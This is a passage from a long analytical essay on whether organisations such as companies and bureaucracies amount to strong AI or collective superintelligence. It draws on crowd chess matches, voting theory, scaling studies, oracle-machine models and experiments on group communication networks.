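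To count as strong AI in the ability sense, an organisation only needs to solve about the same range of problems as a person, and it can plausibly do so by giving each problem to a suitable employee. To be more intelligent than a person, it has to combine its employees' abilities to do things none of them could do alone. How well it can do this depends on the task.

### Work that can be divided

Organisations do best on work that they can split among many people. As Arbital points out, Boeing's best passenger aircraft is probably far better than any that one engineer could design alone. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gives the example of a SpaceX rocket. One engineer knows about engines, another about aerodynamics, a third about structures and a fourth about electronics, and no one person could match all four in their own fields.

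*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Morford and colleagues, 2025) attributes the advantage of groups to their greater computational resources. A group takes in more information than an individual, remembers more, processes more and has more ways to act. But it also has to coordinate its members. Ten engineers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. Aircraft manufacturers keep this manageable by dividing the aircraft into parts and fixing how the parts connect, so that the wing's designers need only a few facts about the engine.

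Miles thinks that specialisation makes a company's intelligence broader than a person's but no higher. The company is only as good at designing engines as its best engine designer. This is true of each speciality, but it slightly understates the company's ability, because making the parts work together is a further problem that no specialist could solve alone.

### Finding a good strategy

Dividing the work helps much less when the task is to find a single good plan. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when the best human players were still stronger than computers. The company could follow its strongest player's advice, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that player, so it would lose to the world champion. Today it could win by running a program, but then the program would be choosing the moves.

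Yudkowsky believes that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. They often seem worse than even their own chief executive. In his terms, they are not "instrumentally efficient", which would mean that we could never find a better way for them to achieve their goals. A comment on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* contrasts them with chess programs. When a modern program makes a strange move, even a strong human player should assume that the move is good. Nobody should assume this about a corporation's decisions, since its share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had long considered a mistake.

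This is good evidence that corporations are not superintelligent, but it doesn't show that they are worse strategists than a typical person. A large company has thousands of critics, and some of them will be right about any given decision. To show that, we would need to know whether one critic, chosen in advance, would have run the company better over many decisions.

### Kasparov against the World

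Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played on the internet against a "World team" that anyone could join. The game began on 21 June 1999 and lasted four months. The players made one move a day, and the World team chose its moves by vote. Microsoft, which hosted the game, counted more than 50,000 voters in total.

*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes how the World team chose its moves. Four coaches, aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move without consulting the others. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and at least nine in ten saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest met on a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 regular analysts emerged. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, became the link between the board and the voters.

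In *kasparov versus the world*, Nielsen credits Krush with much of the team's strength. She published a tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each, so people didn't waste time on ideas others had already refuted. On move 10 she suggested a queen move that nobody had tried before, and Kasparov admired it. From then until move 50, the World always played the move she recommended.

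Then the team's procedures began to fail. On move 51 a weaker move narrowly won the vote, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, but a participant named Martin Sims then single-handedly produced 5% of the vote for a bad move. The World played another weak move on move 52, and its mistake on move 54 lost the game in theory. On move 58 an email reached Krush late, and her recommendation did not appear on the site in time. The voters chose a move the analysts already knew would lose quickly, and Kasparov won four moves later.

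Nielsen concludes that the World played better than any of its members could have alone, while Yudkowsky emphasises that it lost. These views are compatible, because the team could be stronger than Krush and still weaker than Kasparov. Kasparov said he put more energy into this game than into any other in his career, even though he could read much of his opponents' discussion.

It is less clear that the size of the crowd mattered much. A tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought that Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few grandmasters, while everyone else followed their advice. The commenter put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov, a gap at which the weaker player normally scores about 10% to 15%. But slow games reduce such gaps, because the weaker player can consult books and try out moves on a board. The commenter had trouble winning slow games even against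 people rated 1,000 points lower. Some of the World's success may therefore have come from having a day for each move.

Champions have usually won later games of this kind. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Magnus Carlsen beat a team from his own country, Norway, in 2014. Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024. But AP's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen forced into a draw* reports that more than 143,000 people drew with Carlsen in 2025. So a well-coached crowd can sometimes match the best individual in the world, but none of these crowds won.

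Companies probably find it harder than chess teams to pool ideas about strategy. The World's analysts could test a suggested move by working through the possible replies, and anyone could check their work, but a board of directors considering a merger cannot try it out first.

### Work that has to be done in order

In some tasks, each step depends on the one before. Miles gives the example of a simulation that has to calculate what happens in each of a thousand seconds. Nobody can start on the hundredth second until someone has finished the ninety-ninth, so adding people does not speed up the work.

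Most tasks are partly like this. If $s$ is the time that the sequential part takes and $p$ is the time one person would need for the part that people can share, then $n$ people need at least

$$T(n) = s + \frac{p}{n}$$

Suppose a new car needs 100 months of work, of which 10 have to be done one step at a time. One engineer takes 100 months, ten take 19, and ninety take 11. No number of engineers can do it in less than 10 months, and in practice they would also spend time coordinating.

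Miles therefore separates throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one item. Posting a disk full of data has high throughput and high latency, because a huge amount of data arrives at once, but only after several days. Similarly, our benefits office may decide 10,000 claims a week, far more than any person could, while each applicant waits two months for an answer that one competent official could have given in an afternoon.

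An organisation can still react quickly if it has done its thinking beforehand. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), considers someone who steals chewing gum from Target, a retail chain. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but no faster than anyone else could. Target contributed its intelligence months or years earlier, when it worked out the procedures and incentives that put an employee in the shop. This works for shoplifting because Target can foresee it. When something unforeseen happens, either one employee has to improvise or the organisation has to deliberate at its usual pace.

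### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Bostrom distinguished speed, quality and collective superintelligence in his book. According to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance in many very general domains is vastly better than that of any current cognitive system.

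An explainer on AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, applies the three forms of superintelligence to corporations. It says corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, because they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. They lack speed superintelligence, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. The explainer argues that they also lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

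The claim about the physicists is plausible, but nobody can test it. Einstein also had help, notably from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry that general relativity needed. The example suggests that a crowd of average people can't replace an exceptional one, but an organisation could also hire Einstein and a collaborator like Grossmann to help him.

Speed is the most useful of the three advantages. As *Superintelligence 5* points out, a mind that thinks ten times as fast as a person can generally do whatever ten people could, by doing the parts of the job one after another, and it doesn't need to communicate with anyone. But ten people can't always match the fast mind. For example, it would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time one person takes, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

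No existing organisation counts as a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because it would have to be vastly better than the cognitive systems of the early twenty-first century, which include today's companies and governments. He allows that humanity's present collective intelligence might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. An ordinary company could therefore fall far short of the definition and still greatly outperform any person at many tasks.

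### Choosing the best of many ideas

A group can also ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. Miles built a simple model of this, in which the quality of a person's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of ideas therefore score between 80 and 120. If $n$ people each suggest one idea and the group always picks the best, its expected quality is

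$$100 + 20\,e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people, $e_n$ is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, so the expected quality is about 111. It rises to about 131 for 10 people, 150 for 100 and 165 for 1,000.

Miles gives lower figures in the video: 107 for two people, about 125 for 100 and about 135 for 1,000. These imply a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12, not 20. With the correct figures, large groups score higher than Miles suggests, but the returns still diminish. Going from 10 people to 100 adds about 19 points, and from 100 to 1,000 about 15. If seven billion people each suggested an idea, the best would score about 228.

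The scores are on an arbitrary scale, so 165 does not mean 65% better than 100. How often a person would do as well alone is a more informative measure. About one idea in 1,700 scores 165 or more, so a thousand people are very unlikely to include anyone who regularly has such ideas, but they can expect to have one between them. But as Miles says, the group never has an idea that no human could have thought of. One person with enough time to make a thousand independent attempts would do as well.

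The model makes two generous assumptions. It treats people's ideas as independent, although colleagues have often had the same training, read the same reports and know what their manager wants to hear. It also assumes that the group can always tell which idea is best. We can relax both assumptions by letting $\rho$ be the correlation between the quality of any two people's ideas and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the error that the judge makes in scoring each idea. If these errors are independent, the expected quality of the chosen idea becomes

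$$100 + \frac{400(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{400(1-\rho)+\tau^2}}\;e_n$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5, so half the variance in quality comes from something the whole group shares, and $\tau$ is 20, so the judge's errors vary as much as the ideas do. Each change has the same effect on its own.

| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | One assumption relaxed | Both relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
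| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |

When we relax both assumptions, a thousand people choose an idea that scores about 126 on average. A person working alone would do at least that well about once in eleven attempts. The values of $\rho$ and $\tau$ are only illustrative, but the example shows that a large company could easily lose most of the advantage of its size.

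A judge can also be biased against a certain kind of good idea, which is worse than making random errors. Miles's example is the 37th move of the second game in the 2016 match between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and the program AlphaGo, which played the move. A commentator at first thought it was a mistake, but it did much to win AlphaGo the game. If an employee had suggested the move to a company playing Go, the managers would almost certainly have rejected it. The ideas an organisation adopts are therefore limited by what its decision-makers can recognise as good.

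Members of small groups seem fairly good at judging one another's ideas, at least when a problem has a definite answer. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which Marjorie Shaw gave logical and verbal puzzles to individuals and to groups of four. The groups solved the puzzles much more often. On two puzzles that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong. Someone other than the person who made the suggestion usually rejected it, so people are evidently better at spotting each other's errors than their own.

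Part of the groups' success may come from having four people. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four will solve it is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, even if they never speak. Larger groups don't always do better. In 1952 Donald Taylor and William Faust found that groups did better than individuals at a game of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In a 1938 experiment by Robert Thorndike, groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Perhaps this is because anyone can check an answer to a clue, whereas the words in a new crossword all have to fit together.

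### When a majority is wiser than its members

Organisations often vote instead of appointing a judge. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why this can work. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is independently right with probability $p$. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

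If $p$ is 60% and three people vote, the chance that all three are right is $0.6^3$, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, only slightly more often than one person. But a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time, and as the group grows the figure approaches 100%.

By the same theorem, voting makes a group more reliable only on questions that its members are more likely to get right than wrong. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right about 2% of the time.

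Shared errors undo much of the benefit. Suppose that on half of all questions every member relies on the same consultant's report, which is right 60% of the time, and that on the other half they judge independently as before. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall. But on the questions the report covers, 101 people are no more reliable than one, so the majority's overall accuracy is only about 79%, and adding more members could not raise it above 80%.

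One reader of Nielsen's essay worked out why thousands of weak players didn't ruin the World's chess game. Random mistakes are spread across many moves, so no single bad move gets many votes. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If half the voters choose at random and the rest divide equally between two sensible moves, each sensible move gets at least 25% of the vote and each of the others gets less than 2%.

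Voting does not cancel out a mistake that tempts many of the voters. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on the fifth move of Carlsen's 2025 game, 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing. The move fell only about 700 votes short of being played. The players had coaches and a forum that drew more than 30,000 comments during the game, and Carlsen said that they gave him no chances later on. But they nearly lost early in the game because so many of them had overlooked the same thing.

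### Returns to size

The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that "as the number of employees grows, the amount of profit per employee shrinks", according to a New York Times article quoted in Healthcare Economist's *profitability and corporation size* (2010). The article attributed this to the burdens of bureaucracy. If organisations were good at combining intelligence, one might expect larger companies to get more out of each employee.

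Cities show the reverse pattern. strategy+business' *The Fortune 500 teller* reports that wages, patents and many other things that depend on people interacting rise with a city's population to the power of 1.15, so a city with twice as many people has about 2.2 times as much of each. West thinks cities become more diverse as they grow, while successful companies concentrate on what they do best and get rid of the unusual people and projects that might have led to something new.

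Critics of Benthall cited the finding about companies as evidence that organisations are a poor analogy for AI. But profit per employee is a strange measure of intelligence, and shareholders care about total profit. If the owner of a one-person business earns $100,000 a year and hires a delivery driver, profit might rise to $130,000. Profit per employee would fall from $100,000 to $65,000, although the business had achieved more and nobody in it had become less capable. Benthall replied that an organisation with diminishing returns can still be very good at reaching its goals, and that an AI might also face diminishing returns as it grew.

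*Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes, West and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 31,553 American companies, found that net income rises with a company's assets to the power of about 0.85. Doubling a company's assets therefore raises its income by about 80%, so each dollar of assets earns about 10% less. The result for 3,160 Chinese companies was nearly the same. This doesn't settle the matter, because the study measures size differently, by assets, which include factories, land and cash as well as anything that contributes to a company's intelligence. The analysis also concentrated on profitable companies.

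Both findings are about what a company gains by growing, so we can't infer from them whether it is more intelligent than a person. A company of 10,000 people could earn much less per employee than a company of ten and still solve problems that the smaller one could not attempt.

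## How much of an organisation's thinking is done by its people rather than its procedures?

If a company of 10,000 people solves a problem that a smaller one could not attempt, it might have succeeded because of its methods or simply because of the people it hired. One commenter on *Using existing Strong AIs as case studies* credited the people, and doubted that bureaucracies could teach us much about intelligence, because corporate algorithms "are very simple and consist mostly of calls to human black boxes". The benefits office's doctor is one such black box.

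On this view an organisation relies on its staff's intelligence, as a taxi firm with no cars of its own relies on its drivers' cars. The commenter who called bureaucracies "dumber than mice" had a similar thought, that a bureaucracy without its staff's intelligence could not find its way through a maze.

The objection combines two claims that need not go together, because how simple rules are doesn't determine how much they rely on people. A vending machine's simple rules run without human judgment, while the elaborate rules of a criminal trial consist mostly of questions for people to answer.

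### Procedures that ask questions

The oracle machine is computer scientists' formal model of a procedure that relies on outside help. It extends the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. An oracle machine can also write a question on its tape and receive the answer from an outside source, the oracle. The model doesn't specify how the oracle finds the answer.

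Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, used oracle machines to study how people could check the work of language models. They write the oracle as a function

$$\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^l \to \{0,1\}$$

which takes a question written as $l$ binary digits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. $M^{\mathcal{O}}$ stands for the machine $M$ when $\mathcal{O}$ answers its questions. In their interpretation, $M$ is a set of rules and instructions in ordinary language, while $\mathcal{O}$ is human judgement plus any other outside feedback, such as search results or a camera image.

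The interpretation was meant for language models, but it suits a benefits office at least as well. $M$ is the office's written rules, and the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ includes the doctor. If a doctor with different views takes over, $M$ stays the same but $\mathcal{O}$ changes, and the office may decide the same file differently. $\mathcal{O}$ also includes the tax records the office checks for an applicant's income, so not every oracle call goes to a person.

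The model counts each of the oracle's answers as a single step, whether the question would take a doctor two seconds or two months. An oracle machine can therefore look very efficient even when the oracle does nearly all the work. This is a serious drawback for our purpose, because we have to count the oracle's effort to find out who does the thinking.

### Counting human effort separately

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a model that includes a person in the computation. In this model, the human-assisted Turing machine, a pair describes the difficulty of a problem:

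$$\langle \Phi_H, \Phi_M \rangle$$

Here $\Phi_H$ is the human's effort and $\Phi_M$ is the machine's, and both depend on the size of the problem, $n$. For example, reading a printed text of $n$ characters has the complexity $\langle O(1), \text{poly}(n) \rangle$. $O(1)$ means that the human effort stays below a fixed limit however long the text is, and $\text{poly}(n)$ means that the machine's effort grows no faster than some power of $n$. The human effort is limited because the machine can group the letters that look alike and ask a person to name each shape once, so naming 80 shapes is enough for a page or an encyclopedia.

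In the simplest version of the model in Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, the person answers every question in the same short time. In other versions, which are closer to real office workers, the person takes longer over longer questions, gives the right answer only with a certain probability, or does better for a reward.

Yampolskiy also lists real systems that call on people, such as the cheque-cashing system Cyphermint. Its workers compared a photograph of the customer with an earlier one, more accurately than any biometric system of the time. $\Phi_H$ covers all of the recognition and the machine only transmits the pictures, though a customer might think the machine was good at recognising faces.

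How an organisation arranges its work can also change how much human effort a task takes. Shahaf and Amir considered a person keeping up one side of a conversation. The effort grows in proportion to the number of sentences if the person remembers what both sides have said, but with the square of that number if the person has to reread the whole conversation before each reply.

Offices face the same choice. Suppose a claim produces 20 letters of one page each. If one official handles the whole claim, they read 20 pages. If a different official deals with each letter and has to read the whole file first, they read 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 pages between them. Weber's written files let officials replace one another, but each new official has to reread what the earlier ones have already read.

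### Two offices

An office might forward each difficult claim whole to an expert, who reads the file and decides, and then have a clerk post the decision to the applicant. The procedure moves the paperwork but contributes nothing to the decision. If the expert left to work independently, they could do the job just as well, and the office would be unable to decide any of these claims.

A second office has 1,000 files to rank by urgency. It only asks its clerks which of two files is more urgent, and it combines their answers by merge sort, a standard sorting method. The office splits the files into two piles of 500 and keeps splitting until each pile holds a single file. Then it merges the piles back together in pairs. To merge two ranked piles, a clerk compares their top files, moves the more urgent one to a new pile, and repeats this until one of the old piles runs out. The rest of the other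 pile goes at the end.

Each comparison settles the place of one file, and the last file needs no comparison, so merging two piles of 500 takes at most 999. Adding up all the merges gives a maximum for $n$ files of

$$C(n) = n\lceil \log_2 n \rceil - 2^{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil} + 1$$

where the brackets mean that we round up to a whole number. For 1,000 files the logarithm rounds up to 10, so the maximum is 10,000 − 1,024 + 1 = 8,977 calls. Comparing every file with every other would take 499,500. No method can guarantee a ranking in fewer than 8,530 comparisons, because some answers will at best halve the number of orders that are still possible. The procedure is therefore nearly as economical as it could be. No clerk needs to see the whole ranking, and a different clerk could answer each question.

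If we judged by the number of calls, we would conclude that the second office relies on people nearly 9,000 times as much as the first. This is plainly wrong. What matters is how hard each call is compared with the whole task. In the first office, answering the call is the whole task. In the second, each call asks for a small judgement, and the procedure turns thousands of these into a ranking that nobody could produce just by looking at the files. (Time isn't a perfect measure of difficulty either. A radiologist may need two seconds to spot a tumour that nobody else in the building would have found.)

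The second office's procedure can also correct some of its clerks' mistakes. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, 8,977 answers will include about 90 errors. Having three equally accurate clerks answer every question and taking the majority answer triples the human effort but leaves only about three errors, provided that the clerks' mistakes are independent.

Still, merge sort takes about a dozen lines of code, and all the office's knowledge of urgency comes from the clerks. If they can't tell a desperate applicant from an impatient one, the ranking will be worthless. They also have to agree on what counts as urgent, or the result will depend on who compared which files.

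Other procedures achieve much more with much simpler judgements. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of a vast set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group worked out the starting numbers, and several dozen others only added and subtracted. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 show how this is possible. The gaps between them are 3, 5 and 7, which grow by 2 each time. Someone who has never heard of squares can find the next one by adding 2 to 7 and then adding the result, 9, to 16.

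De Prony's calculators did not need to understand logarithms because the procedure contained the mathematics, and Charles Babbage later designed a machine to do the additions. We don't call a chess program less artificial because it owes some of its skill to its programmers, and the same reasoning applies to de Prony's procedure, which owed its intelligence to the mathematicians who designed it. If designers have put their intelligence into the rules, people or machines can follow those rules without the designers' help. The benefits office, by contrast, still needs its doctor's judgement for every new applicant.

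A small number of calls to people can also hide a great deal of human thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, two competing AI models can convince a judge of the result of a computation with a fixed number of calls to people, however long the computation is. In a simple version, one model sets out its reasoning, the other points to a step it disputes, and a person judges only that step.

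In a court with opposing lawyers, the judge may settle an argument of 5,000 steps by examining one of them, but only because the lawyers have been through the other 4,999. Counting only the step the judge examines would miss nearly all of the human work.

### A department store as a program

Cyert and March's study of a department store is a good test of whether corporate algorithms are as simple as the objection supposes. Besides the rule for ordinary goods, their pricing program had rules for sales and markdowns. To the penny, it predicted 56 of 58 sale prices, 140 of 159 markdowns, and about 93% of all prices.

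The department forecast its sales by similar rules. An extract in Dria's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* sets them out:

| Period | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Next six months in total | Sales in the same six months of last year, minus half the sales of the last month of the previous six-month period |
| February to April | Last year's weekly sales, moved to line up with this year's Easter |
| August and September | Last year's weekly sales, moved to line up with the date when public schools open |
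| May, June, October, November, December | Last year's sales |
| January and July | Half of last year's sales, to the nearest $100 |

If the department sold $120,000 worth of goods in the same six months of last year, and $16,000 worth in the last month of the period just ended, it would forecast $112,000. The first rule makes the total deliberately low. Cyert and March explained that managers were criticised if they missed their forecast and, if they forecast too much, were also criticised for receiving money for stock that they might not be able to use. They were not penalised for a forecast that was somewhat too low. The managers' motives explain why the department had such a rule, but we can predict its forecasts without knowing them.

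The study strongly supports the claim that corporate algorithms are simple, but it counts against the claim that they consist mostly of calls to human black boxes, because the program set nearly all the prices correctly without any such calls. The buyers who set the prices in real life were intelligent, but they hardly used their intelligence for this part of the job, which someone with a pencil and a list of costs could have done.

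However, the buyers had already done the harder work of choosing the goods, and the program took each item's cost and type as given. It could calculate a coat's price, but not whether customers would want the coat. The study also covered only one department of one store. *Organizational Decisions in the Lab* (2020) notes that Cyert, Simon and Trow also found managers making non-repetitive decisions, for which a program that copies last year's sales is no use.

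Firms used simple pricing rules in the 1950s, and many still do. Bailey (2019) observes that many firms set a price by adding a fixed percentage or sum to a benchmark, such as last year's price, or subtracting one from it, although some use complex models or careful experiments. So in many firms, a simple procedure largely determines prices.

### What the written rules leave out

An oracle machine has a sharp boundary between its rules and its oracle. In a real organisation, the staff keep much of the procedure in their heads, so the boundary between procedures and people is harder to find.

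The economist Winter compares a firm's technique to a recipe in *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (2004), first circulated in 1968. A recipe is a program for turning ingredients into a cake, but it contains steps such as "stir until thick" that nobody has analysed further. Winter argues that we could write out the missing instructions with enough effort, but that it is much easier to teach a person to stir than to state exactly how to do it. When we can't or don't analyse a skill, we have to list it as another ingredient, such as a certain number of minutes from somebody who can play a Paganini violin concerto.

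Even a complete set of recipes would not be enough to run a large firm. Winter argues that nobody in one knows in detail how all of it works. Each employee responds to familiar signals, such as a half-finished car arriving on the line or a monthly report on expenses, and the response becomes a signal for someone else. Formal control systems deal with only a tiny part of the detail. Winter thinks the firm holds together mostly because employees correctly expect one another to respond in the usual ways.

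Winter illustrates this by imagining that General Motors decides to make corn flakes without buying a factory that makes them or hiring anyone who has worked in one. Making corn flakes involves nothing secret or advanced, but Winter thinks General Motors would find it harder than introducing new technology into its cars, because the company would lack the web of skills and expectations that an existing factory has. Although it isn't evidence, the thought experiment is plausible.

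Trade unions have tested the written rules more directly through the work-to-rule, in which employees do exactly what the rules and their contracts require and nothing else. This usually slows the work down, often badly enough to serve as an alternative to a strike, which suggests that most of the thinking isn't in the rules. Some of the slowdown comes from employees refusing overtime or favours, and the rest comes from completing safety checks and forms that staff normally know when to shorten.

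Organisations have a good reason to leave so much to their staff. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, asks why firms employ people when they could buy specific services by contract. He gives the example of a secretary, whose employer does not yet know which letters will need typing. The secretary doesn't much mind which ones they are, so a contract of employment lets the employer decide later. In the language of oracle machines, the employer pays for the right to make calls without specifying them in advance. Access to human black boxes is therefore one of the main reasons for having employees, rather than an accidental weakness of organisations.

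An organisation can also influence the answers its people give. Simon and Dearborn gave business executives a description of a company and asked them to name its main problem. Executives from sales and accounting mostly named sales, while those from manufacturing named internal organisation. If working in a department makes people see its kind of problem, then a company partly shapes the judgements it relies on. But people who already think about customers may choose to go into sales, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

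So the commenter was wrong if "algorithms" means everything that makes an organisation's behaviour regular, because the full pattern of habits, signals and expectations is far from simple. But that pattern consists largely of things people have learned, and nobody designed most of it, so it gives only limited support to the claim that the organisation's intelligence is artificial.

Winter adds that only a few people in an organisation face unfamiliar signals at a time, mostly because they are new to their jobs. So routine takes up most of an organisation's working hours. But strong AI in the ability sense has to cope with unfamiliar problems, and an organisation depends most on its people's judgement when it faces such problems.

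### Neurons and limbs

ialdabaoth's answer to part of the objection was that a brain's decisions also trace back to single neurons.

This is a good answer to the objection that people make an organisation's decisions, but it doesn't answer the objection about black boxes, because a neuron is not itself a general intelligence. No neuron in the doctor's brain could examine a patient, so that ability must come from the way the neurons work together, but the doctor could examine a patient without help from the benefits office.

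A brain is like an extreme version of the office that ranks files, because it makes an enormous number of decisions, each trivial compared with the whole task. An organisation resembles a brain only where its own decisions are also numerous and trivial. The comparison works quite well for de Prony's calculators, but not at all for an office that forwards its claims to an expert.

Another reply in the same discussion was that a creature can have a simple mind and complex limbs. If the limbs are the employees, then the organisation isn't a strong AI, because a strong AI can't have a simple mind. The comparison also fails because a hand, however complex, doesn't decide what to pick up, while employees do reason about what the organisation should do. In the benefits office, the doctor decides whether the applicant can work, and the lawyers decide whether the refusal will survive an appeal.

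An octopus would be a better comparison. About two-thirds of its neurons are in its arms, which can explore and grasp without much direction from the brain. We count the arms' abilities as the octopus's own, so perhaps we should count the staff's abilities as the organisation's. But an octopus's arm develops and functions as part of the octopus, whereas employees learned to reason before they joined, use the same ability outside work, and can take it to another employer.

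### Replacing the people

Organisations regularly replace their people, and seeing what changes is one way to find out what those people contribute. When a benefits office appoints a new doctor and goes on deciding claims as before, this shows only that the office doesn't depend on one particular doctor. Whichever doctor holds the post may still do the thinking, just as a torch still gets its power from batteries after we change them.

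We learn more when the replacement is less able. Suppose a school-leaver with a good manual can assess applicants as accurately as the doctor did. The manual must then be doing work that once required years of medical training. De Prony produced mathematical tables in this way, using people who knew little mathematics.

Replacing someone senior can change an organisation even if its rules stay the same. Winter considers a company president from finance who succeeds a former production engineer. He thinks the company's technique changes before the new president makes a phone call, because the same procedures now belong to a different "frame of experience and analogy". If he is right, the president's contribution is not in the rulebook.

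We could try to measure the shares contributed by people and rules by removing each in turn. Suppose a doctor following a benefits office's rules decides 90% of claims correctly. Without the rules, the doctor would get 80% right. The rules with a coin toss in place of the doctor would get 55% right, and a coin toss alone would get 50%. Removing the rules lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and removing the doctor lowers it by 35. These losses add up to 45 points, but the office is only 40 points more accurate than a coin toss, so the losses can't be shares of that improvement.

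The sum is too large because the rules and the doctor each make the other more useful. The rules get the right documents to the doctor, which helps only if there is a doctor to read them. So there may be no single correct way to divide the thinking between them. Still, this office would do much worse without its doctor than without its rules. To measure what rules and structure add, researchers need to keep the same people and change the arrangement, and some experiments have done this.

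Replacing people with fixed rules removes the human black boxes. The department store could have let a program set its ordinary prices and lost very little. The benefits office could replace its doctor with a table that assigns points for limitations such as being unable to walk 50 metres or hold a pen. A clerk or a computer could add up the points, and every part of the decision would then come from something people had made.

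But such an office would cope badly with an applicant whose illness comes and goes, or whose condition isn't in the table. A doctor would notice that the case was unusual and think about it, whereas the table would give it a low score. The office would have become more artificial but less flexible, and it needs to be both artificial and flexible to count as strong AI in the ability sense.

Fixed rules could in principle be so good that nothing was lost, but someone would have to spell out every instruction that relies on judgement, like Winter's "stir until thick". Nobody has managed this by hand for most professional judgement. AI agents can now make some of these judgements without anyone writing out the rules, and unlike the doctor, they are artificial. But an office that forwarded every claim to such an agent would still do none of the thinking itself.

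## What does structure add when the members stay the same?

Suppose the benefits office keeps all its staff but lets clerks send a file straight to the doctor instead of through a supervisor. If it then decides more claims correctly, the improvement must come from the new channel, because the staff are no more capable than before. Such a test is hard to run with people because they would have had practice by the time the office tried its second arrangement. Researchers therefore usually assign different people from the same pool to each arrangement at random, so that the groups are likely to be similar.

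They also need a suitable comparison. A group can beat its average member just by voting or picking the best of several independent ideas, so beating one person working alone doesn't show that a particular division of roles or set of communication channels helped.

### Five students and six symbols

In the 1940s Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at MIT, developed a way to describe a group as a set of points joined by channels. The distance between two members is the number of links a message has to cross. The most central member has the smallest total distance to everyone else. If five people form a line, the total is 6 for the person in the middle and 10 for each person at an end. In a circle of five, everyone's total is 6, so all five are equally central.

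Leavitt (1949) used Bavelas's ideas in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns upon Group Performance* to test whether the shape of a group's communication network affects how well the group works. A hundred MIT undergraduates were split into groups of five. Each group sat around a partitioned table and communicated only by pushing written cards through slots. Each student had a list of five symbols out of a possible six. A different symbol was missing from each list, so only one symbol appeared on all five, and everyone had to find out which it was.

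By blocking some of the slots, Leavitt created four networks. Five groups used each one, and each group solved fifteen problems.

- Circle: each student could write to two neighbours.
- Chain: this was the circle with one link removed.
- Y: three branches met at one student, and one of the branches was two students long.
- Wheel: four students could write only to the fifth, at the centre.

Every network needs at least eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. For $n$ people the minimum is $2(n-1)$. But perfectly coordinated students would finish faster in a circle than in a wheel. If each person can write one message per unit of time, the wheel needs five units, one for the outer students to write to the centre and four for the centre to write the answers. The circle can finish in three if neighbours swap information simultaneously, although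 this takes 14 messages.

Real students were slower in the circle network. The table shows averages over the five groups in each network. For time and messages, it uses each group's best correct trial.

| Network | Fastest trial (seconds) | Fewest messages | Errors over 15 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50.4 | 19.6 | 16.6 |
| Chain | 53.2 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Y | 35.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Wheel | 32.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

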